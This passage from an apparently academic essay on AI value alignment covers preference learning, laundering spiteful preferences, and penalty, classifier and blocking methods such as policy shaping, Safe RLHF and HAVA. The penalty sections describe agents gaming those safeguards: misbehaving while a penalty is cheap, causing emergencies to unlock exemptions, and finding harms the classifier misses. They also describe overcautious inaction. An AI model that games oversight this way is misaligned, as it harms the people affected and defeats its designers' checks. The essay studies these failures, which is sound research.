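If Alice is selfish, Bob's well-being still counts in full, because the sum includes his own utility. This is why Russell can say that a well-designed machine will not behave like the people it learns from, even if they are sadists. An agent that serves only Alice lacks this protection, because it maximises $U_A$ and gives Bob's well-being no weight if $C_{AB}$ is zero.

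A machine that serves everyone can still act on spite. If $C_{AB}$ is −0.5, Bob's well-being counts only half. If three people feel that way about him, his weight falls to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the sum Robbie maximises rises when Bob does worse. Russell regards negative altruism as the really problematic case, and takes his remedy from John Harsanyi, the economist who introduced preference utilitarianism. Harsanyi proposed ignoring preferences that come from "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" when adding up people's utilities, because goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. Russell thinks designers may reasonably do the same, though cautiously. In slides posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he put the rule more bluntly: "Zero out negative-altruism preferences", and listed pride and envy alongside sadism.

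Russell explicitly distinguishes ordinary greed from negative altruism. An Alice who shrinks Bob's share to enlarge her own is not negatively altruistic, so the exclusion does not rule out plan A. Harsanyi's reason for the exclusion seems to apply more widely than his rule. An agent that carries out plan A helps its principal by harming the neighbours, who lose the same six units whether the principal's motive is malice or greed. If goodwill cannot oblige anyone to help with that, the argument supports limiting harm as well as removing malice.

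The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of exclusion "laundering" preferences. He distinguished filters on what goes into a collective decision from filters on what comes out, such as rights. Cutting a negative weight is an input filter and the constraint $v \ge 0$ is an output filter, so only the constraint stops a selfish principal's agent from picking A.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng would launder preferences more thoroughly. He argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for others' welfare, whether altruistic or malicious. This rule is reasonable for someone who already counts everyone's welfare directly. In an agent that serves one person it would backfire, because it would delete an impartial principal's weight of 1 as well as a spiteful principal's −0.5, and the impartial principal's agent would switch from C to A.

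### Deciding which preferences are antisocial

Correcting spiteful preferences requires deciding what counts as spite, and people who study spite define it differently. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines a spiteful agent as one that is, at least under some conditions, intrinsically motivated to frustrate what others want. This covers a person who wants wrongdoers to suffer for its own sake, but not one who punishes them to deter others. The Edge essay distinguishes spite from "altruistic punishment" of people who break social norms, but the term doesn't specify the punisher's motive. In any single case, both kinds of punisher accept a loss to make somebody worse off, so a learner that sees only the choice would assign a negative weight to that person's welfare either way. If the designer removes that weight, she may also remove the principal's willingness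 to enforce the rules his neighbours depend on.

An older objection concerns the authority to filter preferences at all. In *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, Heath (1988) criticised Harsanyi for excluding decisions people make rashly or in strong excitement. Heath argued that this exclusion made the theory internally inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual liberty.

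Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) gives an account of filtering that partly answers this. Harsanyi distinguishes a person's actual preferences from his informed preferences, which are those he would have if he knew the relevant facts and made full use of them. A man with pneumonia who asks for a useless drug because he thinks it is the best one has a mistaken preference. His informed preference is for the drug that works. For Harsanyi, a person's informed preferences depend on his own considered judgement, even about addiction. If an addict weighs the facts and concludes that he is better off keeping the habit, then keeping it is his informed preference.

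This reply works for ignorance and haste. It doesn't cover spite, because a man can know every relevant fact and still enjoy his neighbour's losses. A designer who reduces the weight on this preference is overruling him on moral grounds, and it would be misleading to call this a correction of his errors. The best defence is probably Harsanyi's other argument, about goodwill. The agent declines to help with the harm, which leaves the man as free as he was before he had an agent.

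Envy makes the line harder to draw. Russell thinks that negative altruism comes less from sadism than from envy and pride, and that it is more common than one might expect. He repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood. The farmer had lost his house, his fields, his animals and one of his children, but said he was pretty happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all of his. Suppose a principal cares about the neighbours at a rate $c$, but also resents any lead they have over him, and enjoys any lead he has over them, at a rate $e$. His utility is

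$$u + cv - e(v - u) = (1 + e)\left(u + \frac{c - e}{1 + e}\, v\right)$$

The factor in front doesn't affect his ranking of the plans, so he chooses like someone whose weight is $(c - e)/(1 + e)$. With $c = 0.8$ and $e = 0.5$, that weight is 0.2, and he picks plan A. A man with no envy who cares at a rate of 0.2 also picks A, and the two agree on every other choice between such payoffs. If the designer could delete envy, the first man's weight would rise to 0.8 and his agent would pick C, while the second man's agent would still pick A. Cutting negative weights affects neither, because 0.2 is positive. Russell raises this difficulty without the numbers, and adds that pride and envy may be essential to people's self-esteem, so ignoring them could also do harm.

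Envy can also look like fairness. Two men are each offered a choice between 5 points for themselves and 5 for their neighbours, or 6 for themselves and 12 for their neighbours. The envious man loses half a point for each point he is behind, so the second option is worth only 3 to him and he chooses the equal split. The fair-minded man loses half a point for each point of inequality, whoever is ahead, so he also chooses the equal split, even though it gives him one point less and his neighbours seven less.

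Better evidence does help here. If the choice is between 5 each and 7 for himself with 2 for the neighbours, the envious man takes the 7 and the fair-minded man still prefers the equal split. But the learner can use this difference only if its candidates include a term for inequality. No single welfare weight fits the fair-minded man, because his first choice requires a weight below −1/7 and his second requires one above 2/3. The designer therefore has to allow for fairness when she chooses the candidates, or the learner will infer the wrong preferences from fair-minded choices.

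### Whether selfishness is a mistake

Harsanyi's concept of mistaken preferences suggests that a selfish principal can be corrected more gently, by showing that he chose A in error. Suppose his true weight on the neighbours' welfare is 0.35, but he believes that plan A leaves them unharmed. He picks A because he thinks it scores 10. If he knew that A does them six units of harm, he would score A at 7.9 and B at 8, and pick B. An agent that knows about the harm can pick B for him without overruling any of his values.

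Behaviour alone can't show whether a selfish principal values everyone's welfare deep down and merely fails to act on it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair made up of a reward function $R$, which is what he wants, and a planner $p$, which turns his wants into behaviour and contains all his biases. The pair fits his behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward function can be paired with a planner to fit any behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour regardless. The following are some of the pairs that fit a principal who always takes the plan that pays him most.

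| What he wants | How he chooses | What an agent with that reward picks from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | Takes the best plan | A |
| $u + v$ | Takes the best plan, but overlooks effects on others | C |
| $-u$ | Takes the worst plan | C |
| Nothing in particular | Does what he does whatever he wants | Any of them |

Watching him in new situations doesn't help, since all four pairs predict the same behaviour everywhere. Preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy in machine learning, doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to that length, so the account in which he wants $-u$ and always picks badly is about as simple as the one in which he wants $u$ and picks well. Degenerate pairs like the one in the last row are among the simplest of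 all, and simpler than the account a reasonable person would give. (This part of the argument is semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language.) The possible losses in their setting are large, because whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

So nobody can establish from behaviour alone that selfishness is a mistake, or that the selfish man wants what he takes, though the second point is easier to forget. When we say that an accurate learner inherits his partiality, we assume that he chooses roughly in line with his wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, and hold that people must share many of them, since we often agree about when someone is being irrational.

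The agreement is stronger in some cases than in others. Russell mentions that the Go champion Lee Sedol played moves that guaranteed his defeat by AlphaGo, which everyone attributes to the limits of human calculation and not to a wish to lose. Russell also thinks a robot should usually attribute a parent's slap to anger and poor self-control, not sadism. The case of a man who takes 10 when he could have had 8 is much less clear, and he may see no error at all. A designer who treats his selfishness as a bias holds a moral view about what he ought to want, and she needs to defend it as a moral view.

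### Armstrong's synthesis of preferences

In 2019, Stuart Armstrong published a research agenda for inferring people's preferences from their mental models as well as their behaviour. It starts with partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes within their mental model between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. Armstrong admits that treating these comparisons as the person's preferences is itself a normative assumption.

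The procedure would elicit partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, chosen not to push the person towards an answer, and record the strength of each preference as a weight. It would then have to work out what the person's concepts refer to in the world, group similar preferences, extend them to situations he hasn't considered, put them on a common scale and add them up. In our example, the principal might say that he would rather have 10 than 8 and that he would rather the neighbours did not lose six units, in each case other things being equal. If the second preference has a weight of 0.2 per unit, the sum is $u + 0.2v$ and the agent picks A.

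People also have meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences, such as "I want to be more generous". Armstrong combines these first and uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences beneath them. If the principal's wish to be generous multiplies his weight of 0.2 by 1.8, it becomes 0.36 and the agent picks B. If it multiplies the weight by more than 2, the agent picks C. An ordinary preference can still outweigh a meta-preference, as when a strong love for a particular person outweighs a vague wish to conform to some standard. Each meta-preference may refer only to preferences below it in the order, which avoids most of the loops that self-reference would create. Further meta-preferences can change the method of synthesis, for instance by favouring simpler values, and the designers check the final result for disasters that the procedure missed.

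The result is a utility function for one person at one time, and Armstrong does not claim that it will be a good one. The procedure filters out preferences that rest on false beliefs, but if the person is selfish or bigoted, the function will reflect that. He has suggested removing anti-altruistic preferences, but only later, when combining different people's functions.

### The selfish person who endorses impartiality

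Meta-preferences matter most for a principal who picks plan A and yet sincerely says that everyone's welfare should count equally. If his own weight on the neighbours is 0.2, Armstrong's procedure can raise it. If it is exactly zero, multiplying it achieves nothing, and lowering the weight on his own payoff doesn't help either, because A remains the best plan for as long as only $u$ counts. The procedure then needs to treat his endorsement as a preference about outcomes in its own right. If $m$ is the share of the final weight that comes from the endorsement, then

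$$w = (1 - m)\,w_0 + m$$

where $w_0$ is the weight he acts on. With $w_0 = 0$, the agent picks B once $m$ exceeds 1/3 and C once it exceeds 0.4.

Russell's discussion of meta-preferences gives a reason to set $m$ fairly high. He argues that wanting one's preferences to change in a particular direction often amounts to already having the new preference. Someone who says he wishes he didn't want so much cake already prefers a future with less cake, but lacks the ability to act on that preference. By the same reasoning, a man who truly wants to give his neighbours equal weight already values their welfare, and an agent that picks C helps him do what he has trouble doing himself.

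But people can endorse impartiality without giving anything up, and they like to think well of themselves. Harsanyi calls a preference spurious if someone only pretends to have it because it seems fashionable or sophisticated, even if he ends up convincing himself. When an addict says he wants to quit, Harsanyi looks for signs that the desire is serious, such as seeking medical help. A comparable sign here would be that the principal gives his agent a standing instruction to pick plans like C and keeps it in force when it leaves him worse off. If he cancels it every time that happens, the case for a high $m$ is weak.

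The blog post *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* doubts that people's views about their own values deserve this much influence. Its author thinks that humans often say things about their values that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them, so each added layer of reflection makes the result less trustworthy. He also objects that Armstrong designs too much by hand, when the history of image recognition favours large models that find their own intermediate steps. A commenter suggested a simpler method, in which the system generates every reasonable way to extend a person's values, finds cases where these extensions conflict, and asks the person about those cases. The author replied that people contradict themselves about unfamiliar cases too.

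I doubt the principal could settle $m$ without some help from the designer, since his selfish choices and his stated ideals are both evidence about him and they conflict. Armstrong adds that people tend to reject any values a machine tells them they really have. He considers involving them in the construction, which might make them readier to accept the result.

### Values that people never get to show

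Even a perfectly rational person reveals only a fraction of his values through his choices. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom, which most people have never made a choice that shows. De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI could infer such values from the values it already knows, because people value many things as a means to something more basic. If Miriam wants to avoid the flu and believes that a vaccine helps, we can predict that she will want the vaccine. Conversely, if she gets vaccinated, we can infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

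He writes the total value of an outcome $o$ as its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus the difference it makes to everything else the person cares about:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Each impact is the expected value from $x_i$ if $o$ occurs, minus the expected value from $x_i$ if $o$ does not occur. Suppose the flu is worth −10 to Miriam and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccine is then worth 1.5 to her, even if it has no intrinsic value. An ordinary utility function would include the 1.5 but not the reason for it, so we couldn't use it to predict that the vaccine would be worth nothing to her if she were immune.

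The proposal is a philosophical argument with a sketch of a model, and de Font-Reaulx reports no experiment. If it works, it should make learners more accurate, but a more accurate learner may not treat the neighbours better. Suppose a principal picks plan B only because he thinks there is an even chance that the neighbours would retaliate against plan A, in which case he would lose 5 points. A learner that observes this choice might infer that he gives their welfare a weight between 1/3 and 0.4, and would keep picking B even when they had no means of retaliating. A learner that correctly inferred his reason would set $r$ to zero for their welfare and switch to A, which would be better for him but worse for them.

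This is one reason to ask whether anybody's preferences are the right target. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, note that humanity includes sociopaths and sadists, and that its moral record gives little assurance that an AI aligned with human preferences would avoid catastrophe. They distinguish psychological targets, such as what people prefer, from normative ones, such as treating everyone equally except where inequality benefits the worst off. Preferences are easier to measure, but they note that this doesn't guarantee preferences are correct. They think the right target depends on what the system can affect. An assistant that can significantly affect only its owner could perhaps follow his preferences, but a system that can shape the whole future should not depend on one person's whims. The agent with the three plans falls in between, and its objective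 should take the neighbours into account because its actions affect them.

Dale and Saad also discuss an argument that selfish values are defective even if their owner would never give them up. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection shaped our values without regard to whether they were correct, which removes our justification for them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer apply this to egoism but exempt universal benevolence. If they are right, a designer has a reason to distrust the weight of zero she learned from her principal and to put more trust in a weight of 1. Richard Joyce's and Sharon Street's versions of the argument would undermine all moral values, including benevolence. Dale and Saad describe the standing of all such arguments as extremely controversial.

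Even a sound debunking argument would not give the designer enough to correct a selfish preference. Dale and Saad compare it to learning that somebody gave you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. You would no longer have grounds for the belief, but it might still be true, and you would have learned nothing about where baobabs come from. Likewise, a principal who lost his grounds for counting only himself might still be right to do so, and he would have learned nothing about how much his neighbours should count.

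## Penalising or blocking harmful conduct

A designer can keep an agent from acting on its principal's selfishness even if she can't prove that the selfishness is a mistake. She leaves the task unchanged and either lowers the score of harmful acts or makes them unavailable to the agent. The main procedures differ in what the system learns, what people set by hand, and whether the reward changes.

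| Procedure | What the system learns | What people fix by hand | Does the task reward change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical embedding | A policy | The moral rewards (an algorithm calculates their weight) | Yes, by adding moral terms |
| Policy shaping | The value of each action for the task, and a classifier of immoral acts | The classifier's cutoff and the size of the deduction | No |
| Policy orchestration | A second reward, from demonstrations, and when to follow it | The choice of demonstrators and a trade-off setting | No |
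| Safe RLHF | A model of helpfulness, a model of harm, and a multiplier | The permitted level of harm | Yes, by subtracting a cost |
| HAVA | Social norms, from recorded behaviour | Mandatory rules and the speed of forgiveness | Yes, by multiplying it |

### Calculating a weight that is large enough

A robot sent to buy something should never steal it, however convenient stealing would be. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, use this example to motivate a method they call ethical embedding. It splits the reward into three parts. $R_0$ is the reward for the task, $R_N$ is zero or negative and punishes breaches of norms, and $R_E$ is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy acts. A policy counts as ethical if no other policy does better on either moral part. The ethical-optimal policies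 are those that earn the most task reward among the ethical ones. The agent trains on the single reward

$$R_0 + w_E\,(R_N + R_E)$$

and the designer needs a weight $w_E$ at which every optimal policy is also ethical-optimal.

Suppose only harm counts in our example, so $R_N$ is −6 for plan A and $R_E$ is always zero. Plans B and C are both ethical, and B is ethical-optimal because it gives the principal 8 rather than 6. Any weight above 1/3 is then enough for the agent to choose B. If the five units that plan C brings the neighbours also count as praiseworthy, C is the only ethical plan and the weight must exceed 0.4. At exactly 0.4, the agent could still choose B because B and C tie.

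With three plans we can read these thresholds off the scores, but a task with many steps can have a huge number of policies. The algorithm first finds the policies that are best at some value of $w_E$ (here A, then B, then C). It then selects those with the highest moral total and solves for a weight at which they beat all the others in every state. Any sufficient weight satisfies the definition, but the same inequalities also give the lower limit of the sufficient weights. As Mayoral-Macau notes in *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments*, the method redesigns the environment without changing the learning algorithm, so an ordinary learner can use the result.

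Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists whenever at least one ethical policy does. For each unethical policy, they raise the weight until an ethical policy beats it, and the largest weight needed for any of them is enough for all. One weight can serve for both moral parts because a policy that is best on each part also has the highest possible sum of the two.

That last step fails when no single policy is best on both norms and praiseworthy acts. Suppose plan F yields 7 for the principal, gives one neighbour 12 units and takes 1 unit from another, in breach of a norm. Plans B and C do best on norms and F does best on praiseworthy acts, so there is no ethical plan and the theorem doesn't apply. If the designer uses a common weight anyway, the agent picks F whenever the weight exceeds 3/17, or about 0.18. To get C instead, she would have to weight the norm separately,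 at more than $1 + 7w_E$. The guarantee therefore covers the easier cases, where duty and generosity favour the same policy.

The definition also requires acts that are praiseworthy but optional. Plan G would leave the principal 100 worse off and give the neighbours 5.1 units, slightly more than C. If we add G to the original three plans, it is the only ethical-optimal one, and the method would compute a weight above 1,060 to make the agent choose it. People would be unlikely to buy such an agent, just as they would be unlikely to buy Russell's robot that leaves its hungry owner to help people in Somalia.

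Rodriguez-Soto, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) describe the multi-agent version of the method as applicable only to small problems, and propose an extension that uses deep reinforcement learning. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) examines a version with several moral values in a strict order, where the agent serves the first value fully before it considers the second. It objects that the importance of a moral consideration depends on the case. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise, but in other cases keeping a promise might matter more than somebody's welfare, and a fixed order can't represent both.

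### Lowering the value of flagged actions

In ethical embedding, somebody has to write the moral rewards. Policy shaping can take its moral information from a classifier, and it leaves the reward alone. Many reinforcement learning agents estimate a Q-value for each action, which is the total reward they can expect if they take it. Policy shaping subtracts a fixed amount $p$ from the Q-value of any action that the classifier flags:

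$$Q'(c, a) = Q(c, a) - p \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[f(a) > \tau\right]$$

Here $c$ is the situation, $f(a)$ is the classifier's score for how immoral action $a$ is, and $\tau$ is the cutoff. The bracketed term is 1 if the score exceeds the cutoff and 0 otherwise.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tested this on 25 text adventure games from the 1980s company Infocom, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. The games often award points without regard to morality, or even reward immoral acts. One gives points for killing a lizard gruesomely, and another gives none for helping an old man. In walkthroughs written by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

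Skilled annotators spent six months marking every morally relevant event in more than 400,000 lines of source code. They recorded whether each event was good or bad, whether it affected the player or others, and how serious it was on a scale from 1 to 3. Theft is a 2 and murder a 3. When two annotators independently labelled 42 scenarios, they agreed on the category every time and on the degree 95% of the time. The labels were used to evaluate the agents, not to train them. The agents got their moral information from a language model trained on everyday moral judgements.

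Setting $p$ to 10 nearly bans flagged actions. The agent draws its action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q)$, so the deduction divides a flagged action's odds relative to each unflagged one by about 22,000. If the classifier flags every available action, the deductions cancel out and the agent chooses as it would without them.

The main measure adds up the degrees of all immoral acts against others in an episode. For comparison, some agents instead lost half a point of reward for each immoral act, and others received perfect labels from the annotations rather than the classifier's predictions.

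| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of remaining points earned |
|---|---|---|
| No moral term | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward penalty, perfect labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Policy shaping with the classifier reduced immorality by 39%, with reductions in 22 of the 25 games. (The paper's text gives 64% and 23 games, but its own results by game don't support these figures.) It also reduced immoral acts at every stage of training, an advantage over a reward penalty, since an agent has to commit an act before it can learn that the act is penalised.

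The loss of points was small, but these agents earned less than 4% of the points available. The human experts earned all of them and accumulated 14.12 points of immorality on the way, so a stronger agent might have to give up much more to behave well.

In the same year, Nahian and colleagues used a similar idea to train agents on both the task reward and a "normative prior", a model already trained to tell normative from non-normative behaviour in text. They balanced the two signals with variations on policy shaping. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the test worlds had 12 locations in total and no objects to interact with, compared with 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects in the Infocom games.

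In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenes. The games put agents in social situations where deception and the pursuit of power can be rewarded. Language models labelled the scenes, whereas annotators had spent six months labelling the Infocom games. Pan and colleagues found some tension between earning reward and behaving ethically, and showed that moral prompts for language-model agents and policy shaping for trained agents could reduce the harm.

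### Switching between two policies

A designer may find it easier to show an agent good behaviour than to classify its actions. Policy orchestration (Noothigattu and colleagues, 2019) uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from demonstrations of the desired behaviour, then trains a "constrained" policy on that reward. It trains a second policy on the ordinary task reward, and at each step an orchestrator chooses which policy acts. *MORAL* (2022) describes this choice as a bandit problem, meaning that the orchestrator learns by trial which of a few options yields the most reward.

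The test case was Pac-Man, where the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. The game awards 10 points for a dot and 200 for eating a ghost that is temporarily "scared", but the demonstrators did not eat any ghosts. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* reports that eating ghosts had a weight of −0.97 in the inferred reward, the lowest of its four weights. The combined player either ate no ghosts or scored more points, depending on the trade-off setting.

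This method can produce help as well as restraint if the demonstrators help, because the constrained policy learns to pick whichever plan they pick, B or C. The selfish principal can't supply the demonstrations. Whenever the orchestrator switches to the other policy, the agent picks A and the neighbours lose six units.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* also objects that the inferred reward blends the game's rewards with the moral penalty, which leaves no separate moral standard for judging actions right or wrong. This hardly matters if the designer only wants the ghosts left alone in Pac-Man, but it would matter if she wanted to reuse the moral part in another game, because she couldn't tell which part of the reward was moral.

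### A separate harm model for language models

The same blending occurs in ordinary training on human feedback, where one comparison between two answers has to express both how useful and how harmful they are. Dai and colleagues separated the two in a 2023 method called Safe RLHF. Annotators say which answer is more helpful and, as a separate question, which is more harmful. They also mark each answer as safe or unsafe. One model learns a helpfulness reward $R$ from the first set of judgements. Another learns a cost $C$ from the rest, with positive values for unsafe answers and negative values for safe ones. Training then seeks the most helpful policy whose average cost is at most zero:

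$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R - \lambda C\right]$$

The multiplier λ adjusts during training, as it did for the three plans. In the experiments, three rounds of this training made a seven-billion-parameter model more helpful and less harmful in evaluators' judgement.

As with the mixture of plans A and C, only the average has to meet the limit, and safe answers have negative costs. If a model gives nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 6, the average is −0.3 and the model passes. Training can therefore satisfy the limit by making harmless answers more cautious while leaving a few dangerous ones as they are. In 2024, Peng and colleagues called this "safety compensation". Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization, instead applies the constraint to every prompt, so a safe answer to one user can no longer offset a harmful answer to another.

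### Turning compliance into a weight on the task

*HAVA* (Hybrid Approach to Value Alignment; Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines blocking with reweighting. People write down the mandatory rules, such as speed limits, and if the agent chooses a forbidden action, the system carries out the closest permitted one instead. A separate model learns social norms from recorded behaviour. The agent can break these norms but is penalised for doing so.

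The price works through a "reputation" ρ between 0 and 1. After each action the system updates it:

$$\rho_{t+1} = \min\left\{\rho_t + \alpha\,(e^{\rho_t} - 1) + 0.001,\ \delta_t\right\}$$

The term $\delta_t$ measures how closely the latest action complied, from 1 for full compliance to 0 for a serious breach. One bad action can therefore reduce the agent's reputation to zero at once, while good behaviour restores it gradually. An agent that starts from zero needs four compliant actions to reach 1 with α = 10 (0.001, 0.012, 0.141, 1), and 45 with α = 0.1.

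The system multiplies positive task rewards by ρ and negative ones by 2 − ρ, so an agent with no reputation earns nothing for its successes and has its negative rewards doubled. This places HAVA between the two kinds of tool. A breach reduces the agent's reward, as a penalty would, but the size of the reduction depends on how much task reward is at stake while its reputation recovers. Reputation changes the weight on the principal's payoff, and the neighbours' payoff never has any weight. If the learned norms forbid harming neighbours, the three plans score 0, 8 and 6, and the agent picks B. It would pick C only if the norms also treated B as a breach, for instance because the people in the data always helped when doing so required little sacrifice.

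In the main experiment, a simulated car had to cross a busy junction as fast as it could. Drivers in the data took between 217 and 225 time steps. With the mandatory rules alone, the agent learned to accelerate abruptly and finished in about 150 steps. With the learned norms alone, it accelerated like a normal driver but drove through the junction without giving way, and finished in about 160. With HAVA at α = 0.1, it waited its turn and finished in 225.

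A statistical test found no difference between HAVA's driving and human driving (p = 0.42). Varys and colleagues take this as proof that the two were indistinguishable, but failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and the "human" drivers were themselves simulated. The comparison between the three agents is better evidence, because it shows what each source of norms contributed. The learned norms are only as good as the drivers in the data. Some of those drivers broke the speed limit, and the agent trained on learned norms alone copied them. HAVA's hand-written limit prevents this, but its designers concede that it can't tell antisocial behaviour from social behaviour when both are legal.

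### A penalty worth paying

A smaller experiment with HAVA shows how an agent can score higher by breaking a norm. The agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 100 points, losing a point at every step, and a social norm forbids walking on the lawn. One route avoids the lawn, and two others cross it, one breaking the norm more seriously than the other.

| Compliant steps needed to restore reputation | Worst route across the lawn | Milder route across the lawn | Route around the lawn |
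|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

When four compliant steps restore the agent's reputation, it earns the most reward by taking the worst route, because its reputation has recovered by the time it reaches the goal. It goes around the lawn only when recovery takes nine steps or more. An agent trained with this kind of penalty learns to misbehave when little reward is at stake and to behave well just before it receives its reward.

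A fixed penalty has a similar weakness when rewards change. A weight of 0.5 on harm keeps the agent away from plan A while A's reward is 10. If the reward rises to 12, A scores 12 − 3 = 9 and beats B's 8. Ethical embedding has this weakness too, because it calculates a weight for one environment and its guarantee doesn't extend to another where harm brings a larger reward.

This may also explain part of the gap between reward penalties and policy shaping in the Infocom games. The reward penalty was half a point, in games where an agent might score around 30, while policy shaping subtracted 10 from the value of the act. The experiment changed both where it intervened and how strongly, so it doesn't show that changing the policy works better than changing the reward. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that a reward penalty has the advantage that it can respond to what an action actually did.

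### Harms that nobody flagged

A larger reward can't override a block, but a block protects people only from harmful acts that are detected. In the Infocom games, perfect labels cut immorality by 3.00 points per episode, while the classifier cut it by 1.23, about two fifths as much. Given one immoral and one harmless action at random, the classifier scored the immoral one higher 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

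Part of the difficulty is that the classifier's input is only a sentence made of "I" and the action, with no description of the situation, so "I take the money" could describe a theft or a shopkeeper at work. A classifier that used a different kind of moral knowledge, predicting the pleasantness of a scenario, allowed more immorality overall (2.44 against 1.90) but slightly less of the worst kind, such as killing (0.040 against 0.054).

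The agent's own search makes missed harms more likely. Suppose a variant of plan A gives the principal 9.5 units and does the same six units of harm to the neighbours, but the classifier doesn't recognise it as harmful. Once the designer blocks A, the agent moves to the variant, because it gives the principal more than B. In general, an agent that maximises reward over the plans a classifier allows will tend to find harmful, high-reward plans that the classifier has missed. A better classifier misses fewer of these plans, but the agent still has an incentive to use the ones that remain.

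Agents can also exploit a different kind of gap in hand-written norms. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designer never intended. Many norms have exceptions, and Alcaraz's test settings include cases where the agent itself brings about the exception that lifts a norm. For example, a delivery robot that may speed only in an emergency could learn to cause emergencies. The robot would gain its exemption by changing its circumstances, rather than by describing them narrowly as Hare's promise-breaker does.

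### Doing nothing

A very large penalty and a very cautious classifier can rule out useful acts, because nearly all of them carry some risk. Suppose the agent can also do nothing, which gives everybody zero, and that plan B has a 1% chance of going wrong and leaving the neighbours six units worse off. The expected harm is 0.06, so B scores 8 − 0.06λ, and the agent does nothing once λ exceeds about 133.

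An absolute prohibition leads to inaction sooner. If B and C both carry that 1% risk and ethical embedding counts only harm, inaction is the only ethical policy, and the method will find a weight that produces it. If C's benefits also count, the expected benefit is about 80 times the expected harm, so any large weight makes the agent pick C. But inaction is still best on norms while C is best on praiseworthy acts, so no policy meets the definition of ethical and the formal guarantee no longer holds.

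A language model can do the equivalent by refusing to answer. Safe RLHF discourages this by rewarding helpfulness separately and by letting the multiplier fall once the limit is met.

The Infocom agents mostly avoided paralysis because they chose from a list of candidate actions and usually had an unflagged one available. The researchers set the cutoff so that the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of harmless actions in a calibration set. Wrongly blocking an action has little effect on performance when many others would serve equally well, but a large one when no other action will do. In the game *Sherlock*, for example, the share of points earned fell from 4.40% to 2.30% under policy shaping, although results for single games vary too much to attribute the drop to the classifier with any confidence.

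### No reason to help

The Infocom games also contain people whom the player could help, and the annotations record good deeds as well as bad ones. Policy shaping, as tested there, does not encourage good deeds. The classifier flags only immoral commands, and an agent that walks past someone in need has not typed one. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a model of people's well-being could in principle be used to encourage good actions, and suggest combining it with the ban in future work.

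Ethical embedding gives the agent a reason to help, through $R_E$, but only by performing acts that someone has listed as praiseworthy. Dargasz lets the robot on the bridge learn duties to help from experience. If it ignores a person in the river, a "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in the system, tells it that it had a reason to rescue them. The robot then adds a rule linking people in the water to a duty to save them. Further feedback teaches it which duty comes first when it can't fulfil both.

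The robot may then learn that rescue takes priority over the ban on pushing. Dargasz accepts that such a robot is arguably reasoning soundly if it pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. If a shield always blocked pushing, the robot would have to leave the drowning person in the river.

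## Training an agent to ask what would happen if everyone did the same

The agents in the last section learned right and wrong from a classifier, a list of norms or demonstrations. An agent that universalises can work out part of this itself. It uses the payoffs it already knows to calculate what it would receive if everyone followed its strategy, and counts the result towards its score.

### Weighing a universal rule against self-interest

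The usual formula comes from economics. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe an agent with the utility

$$u_\kappa(x, y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x, y) + \kappa\,\pi(x, x)$$

Here $x$ is the agent's strategy, $y$ is the other party's, and $\pi(x, y)$ is what the agent receives when the two meet. The second term replaces the other party's strategy with the agent's own. The universalisation weight, κ, is the share of the agent's utility that comes from this imagined payoff. Alger and Weibull call this family of agents *homo moralis*. It ranges from *homo oeconomicus* at κ = 0, who maximises his own payoff, to *homo kantiensis* at κ = 1, who ignores what others actually do.

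Suppose two agents play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each receives 65 if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 90 and the cooperator 10. Our agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to the other agent cooperating.

| Choice | Expected payoff | Payoff if both chose it |
|---|---|---|
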